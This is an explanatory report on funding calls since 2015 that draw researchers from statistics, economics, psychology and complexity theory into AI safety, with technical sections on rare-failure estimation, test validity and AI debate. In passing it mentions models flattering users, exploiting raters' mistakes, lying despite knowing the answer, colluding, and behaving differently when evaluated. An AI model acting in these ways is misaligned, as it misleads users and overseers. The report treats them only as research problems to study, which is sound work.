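# Philanthropic funding calls that invite researchers from outside machine learning into AI safety

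## What these calls are and what funders hope to gain

A request for proposals (RFP), or call, is a funder's public invitation to apply for money on specified topics by a deadline. Since 2015, several philanthropic funders, and one government institute working with philanthropic partners, have issued calls meant to draw academics into AI safety. Some of these academics work in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data, and which produced nearly all current AI systems. Others work in statistics, theoretical computer science, economics, psychology, law and other fields.

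AI safety is research on preventing harm from AI systems, including harm from systems that pursue goals nobody intended. Staff at the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences noted in *SAFE-AI* (2024), a draft research agenda, that the term "AI safety" has no good definition and that researchers have not agreed on which properties a safe language model should have.

AI alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making systems do what people intend. Developers train a model by adjusting it until it scores well on some objective, which is only a stand-in for what they want. In its 2026 research agenda, Schmidt Sciences distinguished two ways this can go wrong, though they overlap in practice. An objective can be misspecified, so that it fails to capture the developers' intent. For example, a chatbot rewarded for users' approval may learn to please people instead of helping them. An objective can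 also be underspecified, meaning that many different behaviours would satisfy it during training, and the model may settle on one that fails once conditions change.

### From publication to award

The Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK AI Security Institute (a research body inside the British government), shows the usual course of a call. The institute opened applications on 30 July 2025, held a webinar on 11 August and closed the call on 10 September. Applicants had until then to send an expression of interest (EOI), a short application used to decide who may submit a full proposal. The institute allowed one week for shortlisting. Each shortlisted team then had four weeks to write a full proposal and budget with help from a "research sponsor", an expert assigned by the institute. According to the institute's *How to apply*, a panel independent of the sponsors made the final assessment.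 Successful teams signed a funding agreement and were to be paid monthly in arrears, based on reports on agreed milestones, and to submit a final evaluation report. Decisions were scheduled for November 2025, and the awards were announced publicly on 20 February 2026.

An expression of interest (EOI) takes little time to write, which matters most to people who are unsure whether they belong. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, asked for 300 words in its 2025 call and promised a reply within two weeks. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy's staff urged people to apply even if they might turn a grant down, because the call was partly an experiment to measure demand. Schmidt Sciences allowed 500 words in a call the same spring. Its 2026 call had no EOI stage, only a single proposal deadline of 17 May, with decisions promised in the summer.

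The application names a principal investigator (PI), the researcher who leads the project and is responsible for it. The money normally goes to the PI's university, which keeps a share, known as indirect costs, for buildings, administration and other overhead. Schmidt Sciences caps this share at 10 per cent, or $100,000 on a $1 million award, according to the guidance for applicants to a joint call in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*.

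### Two kinds of newcomer

A newcomer to safety is a researcher from any field, including machine learning, who has not worked on AI safety before. An outside researcher is someone whose training and publications are mainly in a field other than machine learning. An economist who has never thought about alignment is both. A computer vision professor who has never thought about alignment is only a newcomer, and an economist who has written about AI incentives for ten years is only an outside researcher.

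A call that welcomes newcomers to AI safety can still be aimed mainly at machine learning researchers. In 2025, Open Philanthropy encouraged people who had "barely thought about" its topics to apply, and it suggested different ways to read its long document for AI researchers with settled interests and for people new to safety. But it justified the call by what "ML research today" could do, and most of its 21 research areas involve experiments on language models. A computer vision professor could move into that work fairly easily, while an economist would have to find a collaborator or retrain.

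Both calls are open to newcomers, but the UK AI Security Institute's call aimed at a wider group. In *The Alignment Project*, the institute wrote that solving alignment would take researchers from many fields "who may have never considered this topic before".

### The main calls since 2015

The Future of Life Institute, a Boston-based nonprofit, ran the earliest of these calls. In January 2015 it issued an open letter asking for research on keeping AI robust and beneficial. Many leading AI researchers signed, and Elon Musk responded by pledging $10 million. The institute's awards announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, lists computer science, law, policy and economics among the fields of the 37 winning teams. The teams were to share about $7 million from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, and the institute reserved another $4 million for the areas that later looked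 most promising.

The Open Philanthropy Project, later simply Open Philanthropy, went on to run its own calls. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), so earlier calls carry the old name. An early call funded alignment research on deep learning, which uses the many-layered neural networks behind current AI. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists awards totalling $14,459,002. For a larger call in February 2025, the organisation planned to spend about $40 million over five months, with more available if the applications were good enough.

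Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt founded Schmidt Sciences in 2024 to support several sciences, including AI. It followed the *SAFE-AI* agenda with a first set of awards in February 2025. A month later it opened a narrower call on inference-time compute, the computing power a model uses while working out an answer rather than during training. In 2026 it opened a broader call, the Science of Trustworthy AI, and a pilot on detecting and correcting deceptive behaviour in models. Tel Aviv University's *Request for Proposals* (2026) advertised the pilot to staff in the humanities and social sciences as well as in engineering and the exact sciences.

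| Date | Call | Funder | Money announced | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Robust and beneficial AI | Future of Life Institute | About $7M awarded | Philanthropic |
| April 2022 (awards) | Alignment work with deep learning systems | Open Philanthropy | $14.5M awarded | Philanthropic |
| September 2024 (agenda); February 2025 (awards) | SAFE-AI, then AI Safety Science | Schmidt Sciences | $10M awarded | Philanthropic, plus model access from OpenAI |
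| February 2025 | Technical AI safety research | Open Philanthropy | About $40M planned | Philanthropic |
| March 2025 | Safety and inference-time compute | Schmidt Sciences | Up to $500,000 per project | Philanthropic, plus model access from OpenAI |
| July 2025 | The Alignment Project | UK AI Security Institute and partners | £15M at launch, £27M by February 2026 | Mixed: government, company and philanthropic |
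| 2026 (deadline 17 May) | Science of Trustworthy AI | Schmidt Sciences | Up to $1M, or $1M to $5M and above, per project | Philanthropic, plus model access from AI companies |
| 2026 (deadline 8 August) | Safety in a multi-agent world | Cooperative AI Foundation and partners | Up to $1M per project | Mixed: government, company and philanthropic |

Even when all of a call's money is philanthropic, grantees may depend on an AI company for access to its models. In its 2025 call *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm*, Schmidt Sciences offered credits from OpenAI and said it was seeking similar arrangements with other developers.

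The Alignment Project goes further, since companies put money into the fund itself. Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences joined at the launch. Schmidt Sciences (2025) described the project as a public-private coalition planning to spend up to $20 million. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, and OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the £27 million total. The institute's rules let each funder score applications by its own criteria. A developer of the systems under study can therefore have a say in which studies it pays for, though the published rules don't give it a veto over the other partners' choices.

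In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, ministers announced a second round of the project for the summer of 2026. The UK AI Security Institute later wrote on the project's website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year but expected to offer other academic grants.

### Why funders look beyond the existing field

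One argument is that other disciplines already have tools that alignment needs. Schmidt Sciences made it most concretely in the 2026 agenda, by listing older problems that resemble those in alignment. Economists study the principal-agent problem, in which one party acts for another whose interests differ from its own. Scholars of contract law know that no contract can cover every contingency, much as no training objective covers every situation. Control engineers design systems to stay stable when their model of the world is wrong. The earlier *SAFE-AI* agenda asked whether statistics, theoretical computer science or metrology, the science of measurement, could quantify how far to trust a system. The UK AI Security Institute adds learning theory, information theory and cognitive science, and it chose a psychologist, Marcelo Mattar of New York University, as one of the project's advisers.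 In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, which announced the first awards, the institute said the range of disciplines reflected its "belief that alignment progress requires a multidisciplinary effort".

Funders believe, but do not know, that answers from other fields will apply to AI. When two problems share a structure, researchers can ask the same question about both, but the answer to one may not hold for the other. For example, an employer can usually assume that an employee wants to be paid, but it is much less clear what, if anything, a language model wants. Schmidt Sciences allows for this, warning that current systems are distinctive because developers increasingly deploy them as agents with tools, memory and long-range plans.

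Funders also argue that AI safety research has too few people and too little money. Michael Belinsky, who led Schmidt's programme, called the science of AI safety "underfunded by philanthropy, commercial AI labs, and the government" in Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025). Geoffrey Irving, then chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, complained at the launch of the Alignment Project that alignment research was moving too slowly relative to AI itself. Open Philanthropy supported its own appeal by saying that its staff had seen many researchers switch into safety and do "impactful work", though it did not say how many.

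Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* calls academics "underleveraged" and observes that the leading AI companies do most of the safety research on the largest models. Companies have little reason to pay for basic safety science, because the benefits may take years to arrive and go to everyone, including competitors. Economists call this kind of research a public good, which is a standard case for philanthropy. The partners in the 2026 joint call applied this argument by requiring applicants to show that commercial interests were unlikely to solve the problem they proposed to study.

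These arguments favour different applicants. A machine learning professor who switches to AI safety eases a shortage of people as well as an economist does, and probably sooner. The case for universities compares them with companies and has little to do with disciplines. When Schmidt announced its first awards, it described "academic expertise in AI" as underused and highlighted three computer scientists already prominent in that field. Only the argument from tools gives funders a reason to seek out economists, and it has the least evidence so far.

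### How much philanthropic money there is

Estimates of total spending differ mainly because they count different things. The narrowest is from the news outlet Transformer, whose main funder is Open Philanthropy. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* puts Open Philanthropy's 2024 spending on technical alignment and oversight projects at around $12 million. Open Philanthropy itself reports spending $168 million that year on technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which includes training programmes for new researchers. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) is broader still. It estimates that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times AI safety and security philanthropy in 2024, which implies $450 million to $750 million from all donors.

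Those sums are already out of date. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving committed $351 million in 2025 and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, again for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding together. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, has directed $266 million to reducing AI risk since 2018, about two thirds of it in the first half of 2026, according to *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026). Somewhat more than $1 billion is therefore a reasonable estimate of total 2026 funding for AI safety in the broad sense. Coefficient does not report technical alignment separately, so the amount for that alone is unknown.

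Open calls account for a modest part of this money. The $40 million that Open Philanthropy planned for its 2025 call equals about a ninth of what it committed that year, and the bulletin's compiler notes that the funder usually finds grantees through its own research. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026), Luke Muehlhauser, who heads one of the funder's AI teams, explained that it had closed one RFP so that staff could recruit founders directly, because it had not received good applications for many of the gaps it wanted to fill. Direct recruitment can also reach other disciplines. Coefficient recently approved an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It made the decision within 12 days of the first conversation, without an open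 call.

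## How the wording of a call decides who can apply

A funder that issues an open call, instead of recruiting researchers directly, can choose only from the people who apply. The call's eligibility wording sets out which people, topics and methods the funder will consider. It affects the result before review begins, because an economist who finds nothing in the call that resembles economics will probably not apply.

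For an outside researcher, more depends on how the funder describes its topics and what evidence of competence it wants than on formal rules about institutions, which are rarely the obstacle. The main technical calls since 2015 have been open to universities around the world and to most other nonprofits. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also accepted start-ups and independent teams for the Alignment Project. The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners accepted independent researchers in their 2026 joint call on systems of many AI agents, if the researchers could find a nonprofit to manage the award.

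### Naming disciplines

The most direct way to invite an economist is to put the word "economics" in the call, as the Future of Life Institute did. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) groups sample topics under computer science, law and ethics, economics, and education and outreach, with a separate request for research centres on AI policy. The institute expected to spend very roughly 50 per cent of the money on computer science, 20 per cent on policy, 15 per cent on law, ethics and economics together, and 15 per cent on education, with the final shares depending on the number and quality of applications. It had about $6 million to award, so the expected share for law, ethics and economics was about $900,000 in total.

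The institute called its own list of topics "very incomplete" and accepted any project meant to make AI more robust or beneficial, rather than more capable. It also asked for work that conventional funders would pass over because it was long-term, speculative or outside the mainstream. Even a sound proposal would generally be a poor candidate if it suited the National Science Foundation, the main US government funder of basic research. That rule favoured researchers whose ideas were too unusual for funders in their own discipline.

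Ten years later, the UK institute built its whole list around fields. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* consists of what the institute calls "discipline-specific questions", and the institute advises readers to click ahead to their own interests instead of reading from the beginning. CIFAR's *Fonds d’alignement demande de propositions* (2025), a French version of the call from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, names eleven areas. Five of them are fields with a life outside AI:

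- information theory and cryptography
- complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires
- economic theory and game theory
- probabilistic methods
- cognitive science

Learning theory, the mathematics of learning from data, borders on machine learning. The other five areas, such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), belong to AI research itself. The list does not include law, political science or sociology.

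The sample questions in a call determine which members of a discipline can use their existing skills. In 2015, the sample questions in economics were about forecasting the labour market, labour policy and how a society with little employment could flourish. UK AISI's 2025 *Economic Theory and Game Theory* has no questions about labour. Its topics include information design (what a better-informed party chooses to reveal) and mechanism design (rules that lead self-interested parties to a good outcome). A labour economist would have found familiar questions only in the 2015 call, and a specialist in contracts only in the 2025 one.

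### Naming methods

Schmidt Sciences asked in its SAFE-AI agenda for tools from statistics, theoretical computer science and metrology, rather than for researchers from those fields. Anyone who knows the tools can respond, so a machine learning professor with a good command of statistics fits the call as well as a statistician does.

The invitation also takes up little of the document. Schmidt Sciences mentioned the three fields in only one of its nine numbered questions for basic research. Most of the others are about testing language models, for example how to detect that a model saw the test questions during training, or how to stop one model from scoring another unfairly. The agenda limits the programme to state-of-the-art language models and systems built around them. A statistician who had never worked with such models would recognise the invitation but would have much to learn before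 writing a proposal.

Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, the agenda for the 2026 call, has more for outside researchers, though they have to look for it. It compares its problems with older ones in other fields only in the introduction, and the questions that follow are not labeled by discipline. Some of these questions use concepts that outside researchers know well. One is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure, which psychologists developed for tests of personality and ability. The agenda also asks for "strategy-proof" evaluations, a term from mechanism design for rules that nobody can benefit from gaming. A psychologist or economist has to get through several pages on two machine learning topics, distribution shift (changes in the conditions a model faces) and inductive biases (a model's tendency to learn some solutions over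 others), before reaching these questions.

### Listing problems

Open Philanthropy organised its 2025 call by problem and did not list disciplines. It showed its priorities among the 21 research areas by putting a star beside eight favourites and a dagger beside three for which it would set a high bar, and left ten unmarked. It advised applicants considering several areas to avoid those with daggers and, ideally, to choose a starred one.

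A companion document, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (for "technical AI safety"), lists eligibility criteria, optional "nice-to-have" criteria and sample projects for most areas. The criteria can be very specific. A project on jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to break its developer's rules, must show the model competently pursuing a forbidden goal, not merely making a mistake or inventing a fact. A project on unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a model, must test whether an attacker with full access to the model's internal parameters can recover that knowledge. Applicants can tell from such criteria what the funder would count as success.

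Open Philanthropy mentioned applicants' academic background when describing one of its favoured areas, estimating the probability of misbehaviour too rare to find by sampling. It called this a favourite topic for researchers "with strong theoretical backgrounds". But its staff also wrote that experiments, where possible, are a more sensible way than mathematics to answer questions about today's models. In the area on theories of how networks learn, applicants had to avoid relying on unrealistic assumptions and check that real networks do not commonly violate their claims, so a mathematician who had never trained a network would need a collaborator.

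The three daggered areas were more transparent model designs, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and "moonshots", meaning entirely new approaches to aligning systems more capable than people. Open Philanthropy said it set a high bar for these areas because researchers had made little headway on them and its own staff "may lack the expertise" to tell a useful proposal from a misguided one. But a philosopher, or anyone with an idea that fits no existing research programme, would most naturally apply in these areas, so the newcomers with the least conventional ideas faced the highest bar.

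All of these funders were open to proposals outside their lists. The Future of Life Institute treated its topics as examples. Schmidt Sciences wrote in 2026 that proposals need not match any question word for word as long as they served the agenda's scientific aims. UK AISI encouraged people who were unsure whether their work was in scope to apply and let the institute decide. Open Philanthropy was the least accommodating. It expected to fund some work outside its 21 areas but to prioritize work within them.

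### Ruling topics out

Schmidt Sciences has relied most on explicit exclusions. In the SAFE-AI agenda it declined to fund five kinds of research, and it gave reasons for most of them:

- Red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a model to find its weaknesses, was valuable engineering but not basic science.
- Socio-technical research, including ethics, policy and governance, was important but would be the subject of separate grants.
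- Conventional formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, probably could not yet establish interesting safety properties of the largest models. A British government agency also planned to fund it.
- New methods for making models safer were outside the programme for the time being, though Schmidt expected some to emerge from the research it funded.
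- Research on catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, was also out of scope. The agenda gives no reason for this.

Exclusions can save applicants weeks of wasted work, but they can also rule out most of a discipline. For example, a researcher in formal verification could apply to the SAFE-AI programme only through an exception for certified robustness, a technique for guaranteeing that small changes to an input will not change a model's output.

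Schmidt Sciences quickly changed what it would fund. In its March 2025 call on inference-time compute, it asked for interventions that "actively enhance model safety", a kind of work it had declined to fund six months earlier. It excluded formal verification and catastrophic risk only where the research had no connection to inference-time compute. By 2026 most of the exclusions were new. Schmidt ruled out searches for jailbreaks that have no link to basic science, work on watermarking, filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs, and projects solely about interpretability, for which it had opened a separate pilot programme. A researcher excluded from one call could therefore be eligible for the next.

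All three of these Schmidt calls excluded policy research. The 2026 joint call, which Schmidt managed for the partners, had a narrower exclusion. When asked for examples of out-of-scope "policy-adjacent" work, the organisers named only research meant to advocate a specific policy or law. That rule would not obviously exclude a political scientist studying how AI agents bargain. Funders send most policy work to separate calls for governance and social science.

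A call that specifies what applicants must study can exclude people as effectively as one that lists forbidden topics. The AI Safety Fund's *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024) required every project to focus on the most advanced AI models and their deployed versions. That condition mentions no discipline, but a theorist who works with simplified mathematical models would struggle to meet it.

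### What applicants must show about themselves

Some funders welcome newcomers in the introduction to a call but then ask for proof of experience in the application form. The Future of Life Institute came closest to resolving this conflict. Applicants to its 2015 call listed up to five representative publications and could list up to five more that were relevant to the proposed research. The institute said it wanted researchers to enter areas that were new to them, "so prior relevant publications are not required". Reviewers still considered the principal investigator's qualifications for the proposed topic, but this was one of eight factors. Another was the role a grant might play in the applicant's career, on which a newcomer could do well.

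The Alignment Project has a wider gap between whom it welcomes and what it requires. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* welcomes people who are "just beginning to explore" the institute's research areas, but it also tells applicants to list five previous outputs relevant to the proposed area of research, and reviewers to look for the necessary "expertise, experience, and track record". These requirements are easier to meet because collaborators' outputs count too and applicants choose the research area that best fits their proposal from the institute's list. Many of those areas are disciplines, so an economist who chose "economic theory and game theory" could reasonably list papers on contracts that never mention AI.

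Schmidt Sciences has asked more of applicants. Submissions to its SAFE-AI call were to build on applicants' existing work, according to a notice from the Computing Community Consortium, a US group that promotes computing research. For its 2025 inference-time call, Schmidt listed the applicant's track record among five published criteria for full proposals but did not say whether a record in another field would count. It also wanted results within 12 to 18 months and invited teams to describe the infrastructure that would let them start quickly. A psychologist who has never run a language model lacks the infrastructure that an established machine learning laboratory has.

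In 2026 Schmidt replaced "track record" with "relevant technical expertise", sufficient capacity and a time commitment that matches the project's ambition. The change may help newcomers from other technical fields, since a statistician's expertise can be relevant to AI safety even if they have never published on it. But Schmidt said it was most interested in the ambitious projects in its larger tier of awards, and there it gives priority to projects that are "demonstrably a primary focus" for the lead investigators. This preference is understandable, because a professor who spends one afternoon a week on a project is unlikely to change a field, but it favours people who already work mainly on AI safety or are ready to give up much of their previous research.

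Outside researchers can also join a project as partners, because Schmidt prefers proposals from several principal investigators and laboratories, and its priority for a primary focus applies only to those who lead. An economist, for example, could join a machine learning group and keep a research programme in economics. Schmidt does not ask technical applicants to combine disciplines in this way, but in its separate humanities call, Schmidt Sciences describes the ideal project as one with co-investigators from both the humanities and AI.

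Of the recent funders, Open Philanthropy asked for the least evidence about the applicant. Its published criteria require a track record for only two of its 21 areas, conceptual work and moonshots. But its topics were the closest to machine learning. The Alignment Project had topics for many more disciplines and required more evidence of competence. The 2015 call was unusually open in both its topics and what it asked of applicants.

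### Four invented applicants

To see the effect of the wording, suppose four professors, all respected in their own fields, consider applying. None has published on AI or has a collaborator in machine learning.

- The statistician estimates the probability of rare disasters, such as extreme floods.
- The complexity theorist studies interactive proofs, in which a weak computer checks the claims of a stronger one that it does not trust.
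- The economist designs contracts for situations in which one party knows more than the other.
- The psychologist runs experiments on how people judge advice from experts.

In the table below, "invited" means the call names the applicant's field or poses a question that the applicant's usual methods could address. "Tolerated" means the applicant is eligible but would have to work out alone how their field connects to the call. "Excluded" means the funder rules out the project the applicant would most naturally propose. The classification covers only topics and involves some judgement.

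| Call | Statistician | Complexity theorist | Economist | Psychologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | Tolerated: any work on robustness qualifies | Invited: proofs that a system has desired properties | Invited by name, but the sample questions are about labour markets | Tolerated: the closest topic is human control of AI |
| Schmidt Sciences, SAFE-AI, 2024 | Invited: measuring confidence in a system | Invited, except for conventional formal verification | Tolerated: the closest topic is groups of AI agents | Tolerated as a designer of tests; studies of people may count as socio-technical |
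| Open Philanthropy, February 2025 | Invited: rare misbehaviour, a favoured topic | Invited: theory of how networks learn, though no topic on interactive proofs | Tolerated: no topic in economic terms | Invited: behavioural experiments on models |
| Schmidt Sciences, inference-time compute, March 2025 | Tolerated | Tolerated | Tolerated | Excluded, unless the study is about people working with reasoning models |
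| UK AISI, Alignment Project, July 2025 | Invited: probabilistic methods | Invited: complexity theory | Invited: economic theory and game theory | Invited: cognitive science |
| Schmidt Sciences, Trustworthy AI, 2026 | Invited: probability of rare failures | Invited: weaker systems checking stronger ones | Invited: evaluations that nobody can game | Invited: validity of tests and biases of human judges |

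A statistician who studies floods can find a suitable call in most years, because funders have long been interested in failures too rare to observe. UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* and Open Philanthropy's list both include this problem. The statistician would have to learn more for Open Philanthropy, which is interested in estimates that use a neural network's internal activity.

The psychologist's eligibility varies most from call to call. In March 2025, Schmidt Sciences ruled out "human-focused evaluation", except for research on people and models working together. Four months later Schmidt was among the funders of the Alignment Project, and UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* covers almost exactly what this psychologist studies. One of its sample problems is whether people can judge an AI system's trustworthiness from signs such as tone and confidence, as they do with human experts. Open Philanthropy's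 area on human oversight, which concerns models that learn to exploit their raters' mistakes, falls between these two. The psychologist could document the mistakes, but Open Philanthropy preferred projects that also show a model exploiting them, which requires someone who can train one.

For the economist, the requirements for applicants matter as much as the topics. The 2015 call did not require relevant publications, so the economist could have applied under its general clause with a project on contracts. In the Alignment Project, the economist's existing papers would have counted as relevant. The topics of Schmidt's 2026 call fit well, but the economist would have to apply for the smaller tier, partner with a machine learning laboratory or make AI safety a main occupation. The joint call of that summer might have been the best match, because its organisers described the risks of interacting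 AI agents as collusion and conflict and were interested in ways for agents to enter into contracts. However, it also required the team to have "relevant technical expertise".

### The case for and against detailed topic lists

A newcomer's first difficulty is knowing what to propose. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* addresses this by summarising the problem for most topics, explaining why it matters, offering sample problems and suggesting what to read. A complexity theorist could pick one of the 34 sample problems and start work without first forming a view of AI safety as a whole. The page was also a convenient answer to sceptics. When Shreyas Srinivas asked "Why complexity theory?" on Lean Zulip (2025), a forum for users of a language for computer-checked proofs, Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI replied 35 minutes later with a link to the agenda.

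Schmidt's inference-time call has no such list. Schmidt asked every applicant a single question: what is the most critical technical safety challenge or opportunity arising from inference-time compute, and how would you address it? The call gives a few examples, with a note that they are not meant to "direct or constrain your creative thinking". This gives an expert great freedom, but a newcomer would have to survey the field, then defend a choice of the most critical problem and present a plan for solving it in 500 words. A call that is open to any idea can therefore be harder for newcomers than one with a long list of set problems.

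The main objection to detailed lists is that they reflect the habits of the people who write them. Open Philanthropy conceded this in the call itself, describing its research directions as "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and denying that they were objectively the most important. UK AISI lists 34 sample problems for complexity theorists but only 14 for economists, and it warns readers not to take the level of detail as a sign of importance. In the version posted on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, the Alignment Project attributed much of the difference to what its own teams and collaborators had worked on. In particular, many of the questions concern debate, a training method in which AI systems argue before a human judge. Irving is the first author of the 2018 paper that proposed it.

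This is a drawback if the purpose of a call is to bring in ideas the field lacks. Applicants who follow the list will tend to extend work the evaluators already know. Those who ignore it risk being reviewed by people who cannot judge their proposal, a risk Open Philanthropy admitted for its high-bar topics. Without the list, the same evaluators would still read the applications with the same bias, and applicants would find it harder to see what they prefer. Newcomers would lose the most, since researchers already in the field often know what a funder likes.

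A list of problems can also direct researchers to areas that the field neglects. The Alignment Project's staff wrote that they had deliberately chosen areas that the AI safety community "currently underrates". The terms a funder uses may matter more than the amount of detail. UK AISI's problems for complexity theorists assume knowledge of technical papers on debate, but those papers consist of definitions and proofs that a complexity theorist can read. Open Philanthropy used a particular machine learning experiment to define success in unlearning, which is harder to follow without a background in that field. This suggests that detailed problems help outside researchers when the funder states them in the terms of the researchers' own discipline, while detailed machine learning problems mainly help newcomers to AI safety who already know machine learning.

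None of these funders reports in its call a test of whether wording affects who applies. Open Philanthropy's 2025 experiment concerned only the demand for funding. Comparing applicants across calls would not isolate the effect of wording, because the calls also differed in money, timing, publicity and backers. A funder could test this by writing two versions of an announcement, one organised by discipline and one by machine learning problem, sending each to a random half of a list of university departments, and counting the applications from each field.

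## Safety problems restated as questions for other fields

Funders usually turn a safety problem into a question for another field by replacing the AI system with something the field already studies, such as a machine with an unknown failure rate or an adviser with its own interests. The field's theorems apply to the substitute, but whether they apply to the AI system depends on assumptions that specialists in the field often leave unstated.

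### Statistics: failures too rare to observe

Suppose a developer tests a model n times and sees no failures. If each test fails independently with probability p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

With 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.0003, or 3 failures in 10,000 uses. At that rate, 100 million public uses would produce about 30,000 failures. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but the developer cannot establish that from these tests. The developer would need 300 million clean tests to lower the bound to one failure in 100 million uses.

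Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) states the general problem, which UK AISI and Open Philanthropy both took up in their calls. Given a model, a precisely specified distribution of inputs and a yes-or-no property of the output, the task is to estimate how often a random input leads to an output with that property. When the true probability is far below 1/n, a sample of n inputs will almost always contain no cases, so it cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

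Two main methods improve on plain sampling. In importance sampling, the researcher draws risky inputs more often than they would occur, then corrects by giving them less weight. This works only if the researcher can find inputs that cause the failure, and Open Philanthropy expected some failures to be too rare, or their preconditions too complex, for that. The second method, activation extrapolation, uses activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes on the way to its output. Even if every output in a sample is harmless, the activations may show that some inputs came closer to a harmful output than others. The researcher fits a statistical model to these activations and extrapolates to the probability of a failure. Hydrologists do something similar when they use 50 years of water levels to estimate the chance of a flood larger than any on record.

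Extrapolated estimates of rare events are only as good as their assumptions about extreme values. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which deals with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, identifies a weakness in the common step of transforming activations so that they are uncorrelated. Uncorrelated activations can still depend on one another, and language models produce extreme activations that remain after the transformation. The resulting estimates were mostly too high. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, but a method that makes every model look dangerous would be of little use. The paper also covers a method that breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones and multiplies their probabilities. For example, nine steps that each have a 1 in 10 chance, given the steps before, give a probability of one in a billion.

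Open Philanthropy preferred projects that test their methods for estimating the probability of rare events on cases common enough to check by brute-force sampling. The test is sensible, but a method that works at a probability of one in a million may still fail at one in ten billion, where nobody can check it.

The main objection to the 3/n bound is that tests of a language model are rarely independent. A developer might write 100 scenarios and rephrase each one 100 times. If the model passes or fails all versions of a scenario together, the 10,000 tests provide only as much information as 100. The bound then rises to about 3 per cent, or as many as 3 million failures in 100 million uses. Real users will also ask for things the test writers didn't anticipate, and Schmidt Sciences suggests that models may behave differently when they are being evaluated. Wu and Hilton's formulation partly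 answers the objection by requiring researchers to specify the distribution of inputs. Readers can then see what an estimate covers, but researchers still have to show that the distribution resembles real use.

### Measurement theory: what a safety test measures

A test can also mislead by measuring the wrong thing. Psychologists address this problem with the concept of construct validity, which they pair with predictive validity, the degree to which scores predict behaviour outside the test. In its 2024 agenda, Schmidt Sciences complained that the scientific basis for AI benchmarks was rarely clear and that developers chose thresholds for worrying scores "only by intuition". In its 2026 agenda, it asks for tests that have both kinds of validity and remain informative once developers start optimising for them.

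A developer might measure honesty by asking a model 1,000 factual questions and counting the correct answers. A model that does not know an answer gets the same mark as one that knows it and lies, so the score reflects knowledge as well as honesty. A test with better construct validity would first record how the model answers when it has no reason to lie, then give it a reason and count how many answers change.

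Predictive validity needs separate evidence. The developer could compare several models' test scores with how often each model misleads people after release, for example in medical conversations. The original quiz might predict this well if more knowledgeable models also happened to be more honest, but it would stop doing so once someone built a knowledgeable model that lied.

A psychologist might object that these methods assume a fairly stable trait. People's answers to a personality test are broadly consistent from month to month, while a language model's answers can change with the wording of a prompt. Schmidt Sciences asks whether behavioural patterns persist across conversations and contexts. This is a reasonable reply to the objection, because psychologists can test whether a trait is stable, and a negative result would also be useful. If a model's honesty depended entirely on context,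 no single honesty score could predict its behaviour.

### Complexity theory: judging a debate between two AIs

Scalable oversight is the problem of rewarding an AI for correct behaviour when people cannot easily check that behaviour. Complexity theorists have studied a closely related problem since the 1980s, the interactive proof, in which a weak verifier checks statements made by a strong, untrusted prover. A good protocol leads the verifier to accept true statements and, with high probability, to reject false ones.

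Debate uses two provers. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a large change to a piece of software. One AI writes the code, and a second claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. The first defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second disputes one step, which relies on a software library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the live system runs a different version. The human judge now has to check only the version number, not the whole program.

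Irving, Christiano and Amodei's *AI safety via debate* (2018) models the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Without help, this judge can answer questions in the class P. If a single AI supplies evidence for it to check, the judge can also answer those in NP, which includes puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify. If two AIs debate for a polynomial number of rounds, the judge can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could settle with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needed exponential time. One example is how to play Go perfectly with a limit on the number of turns.

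The theorem assumes that the debaters play optimally, which may take unlimited computing power, and that the judge makes no mistakes. To apply the result to real training, one must also assume that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

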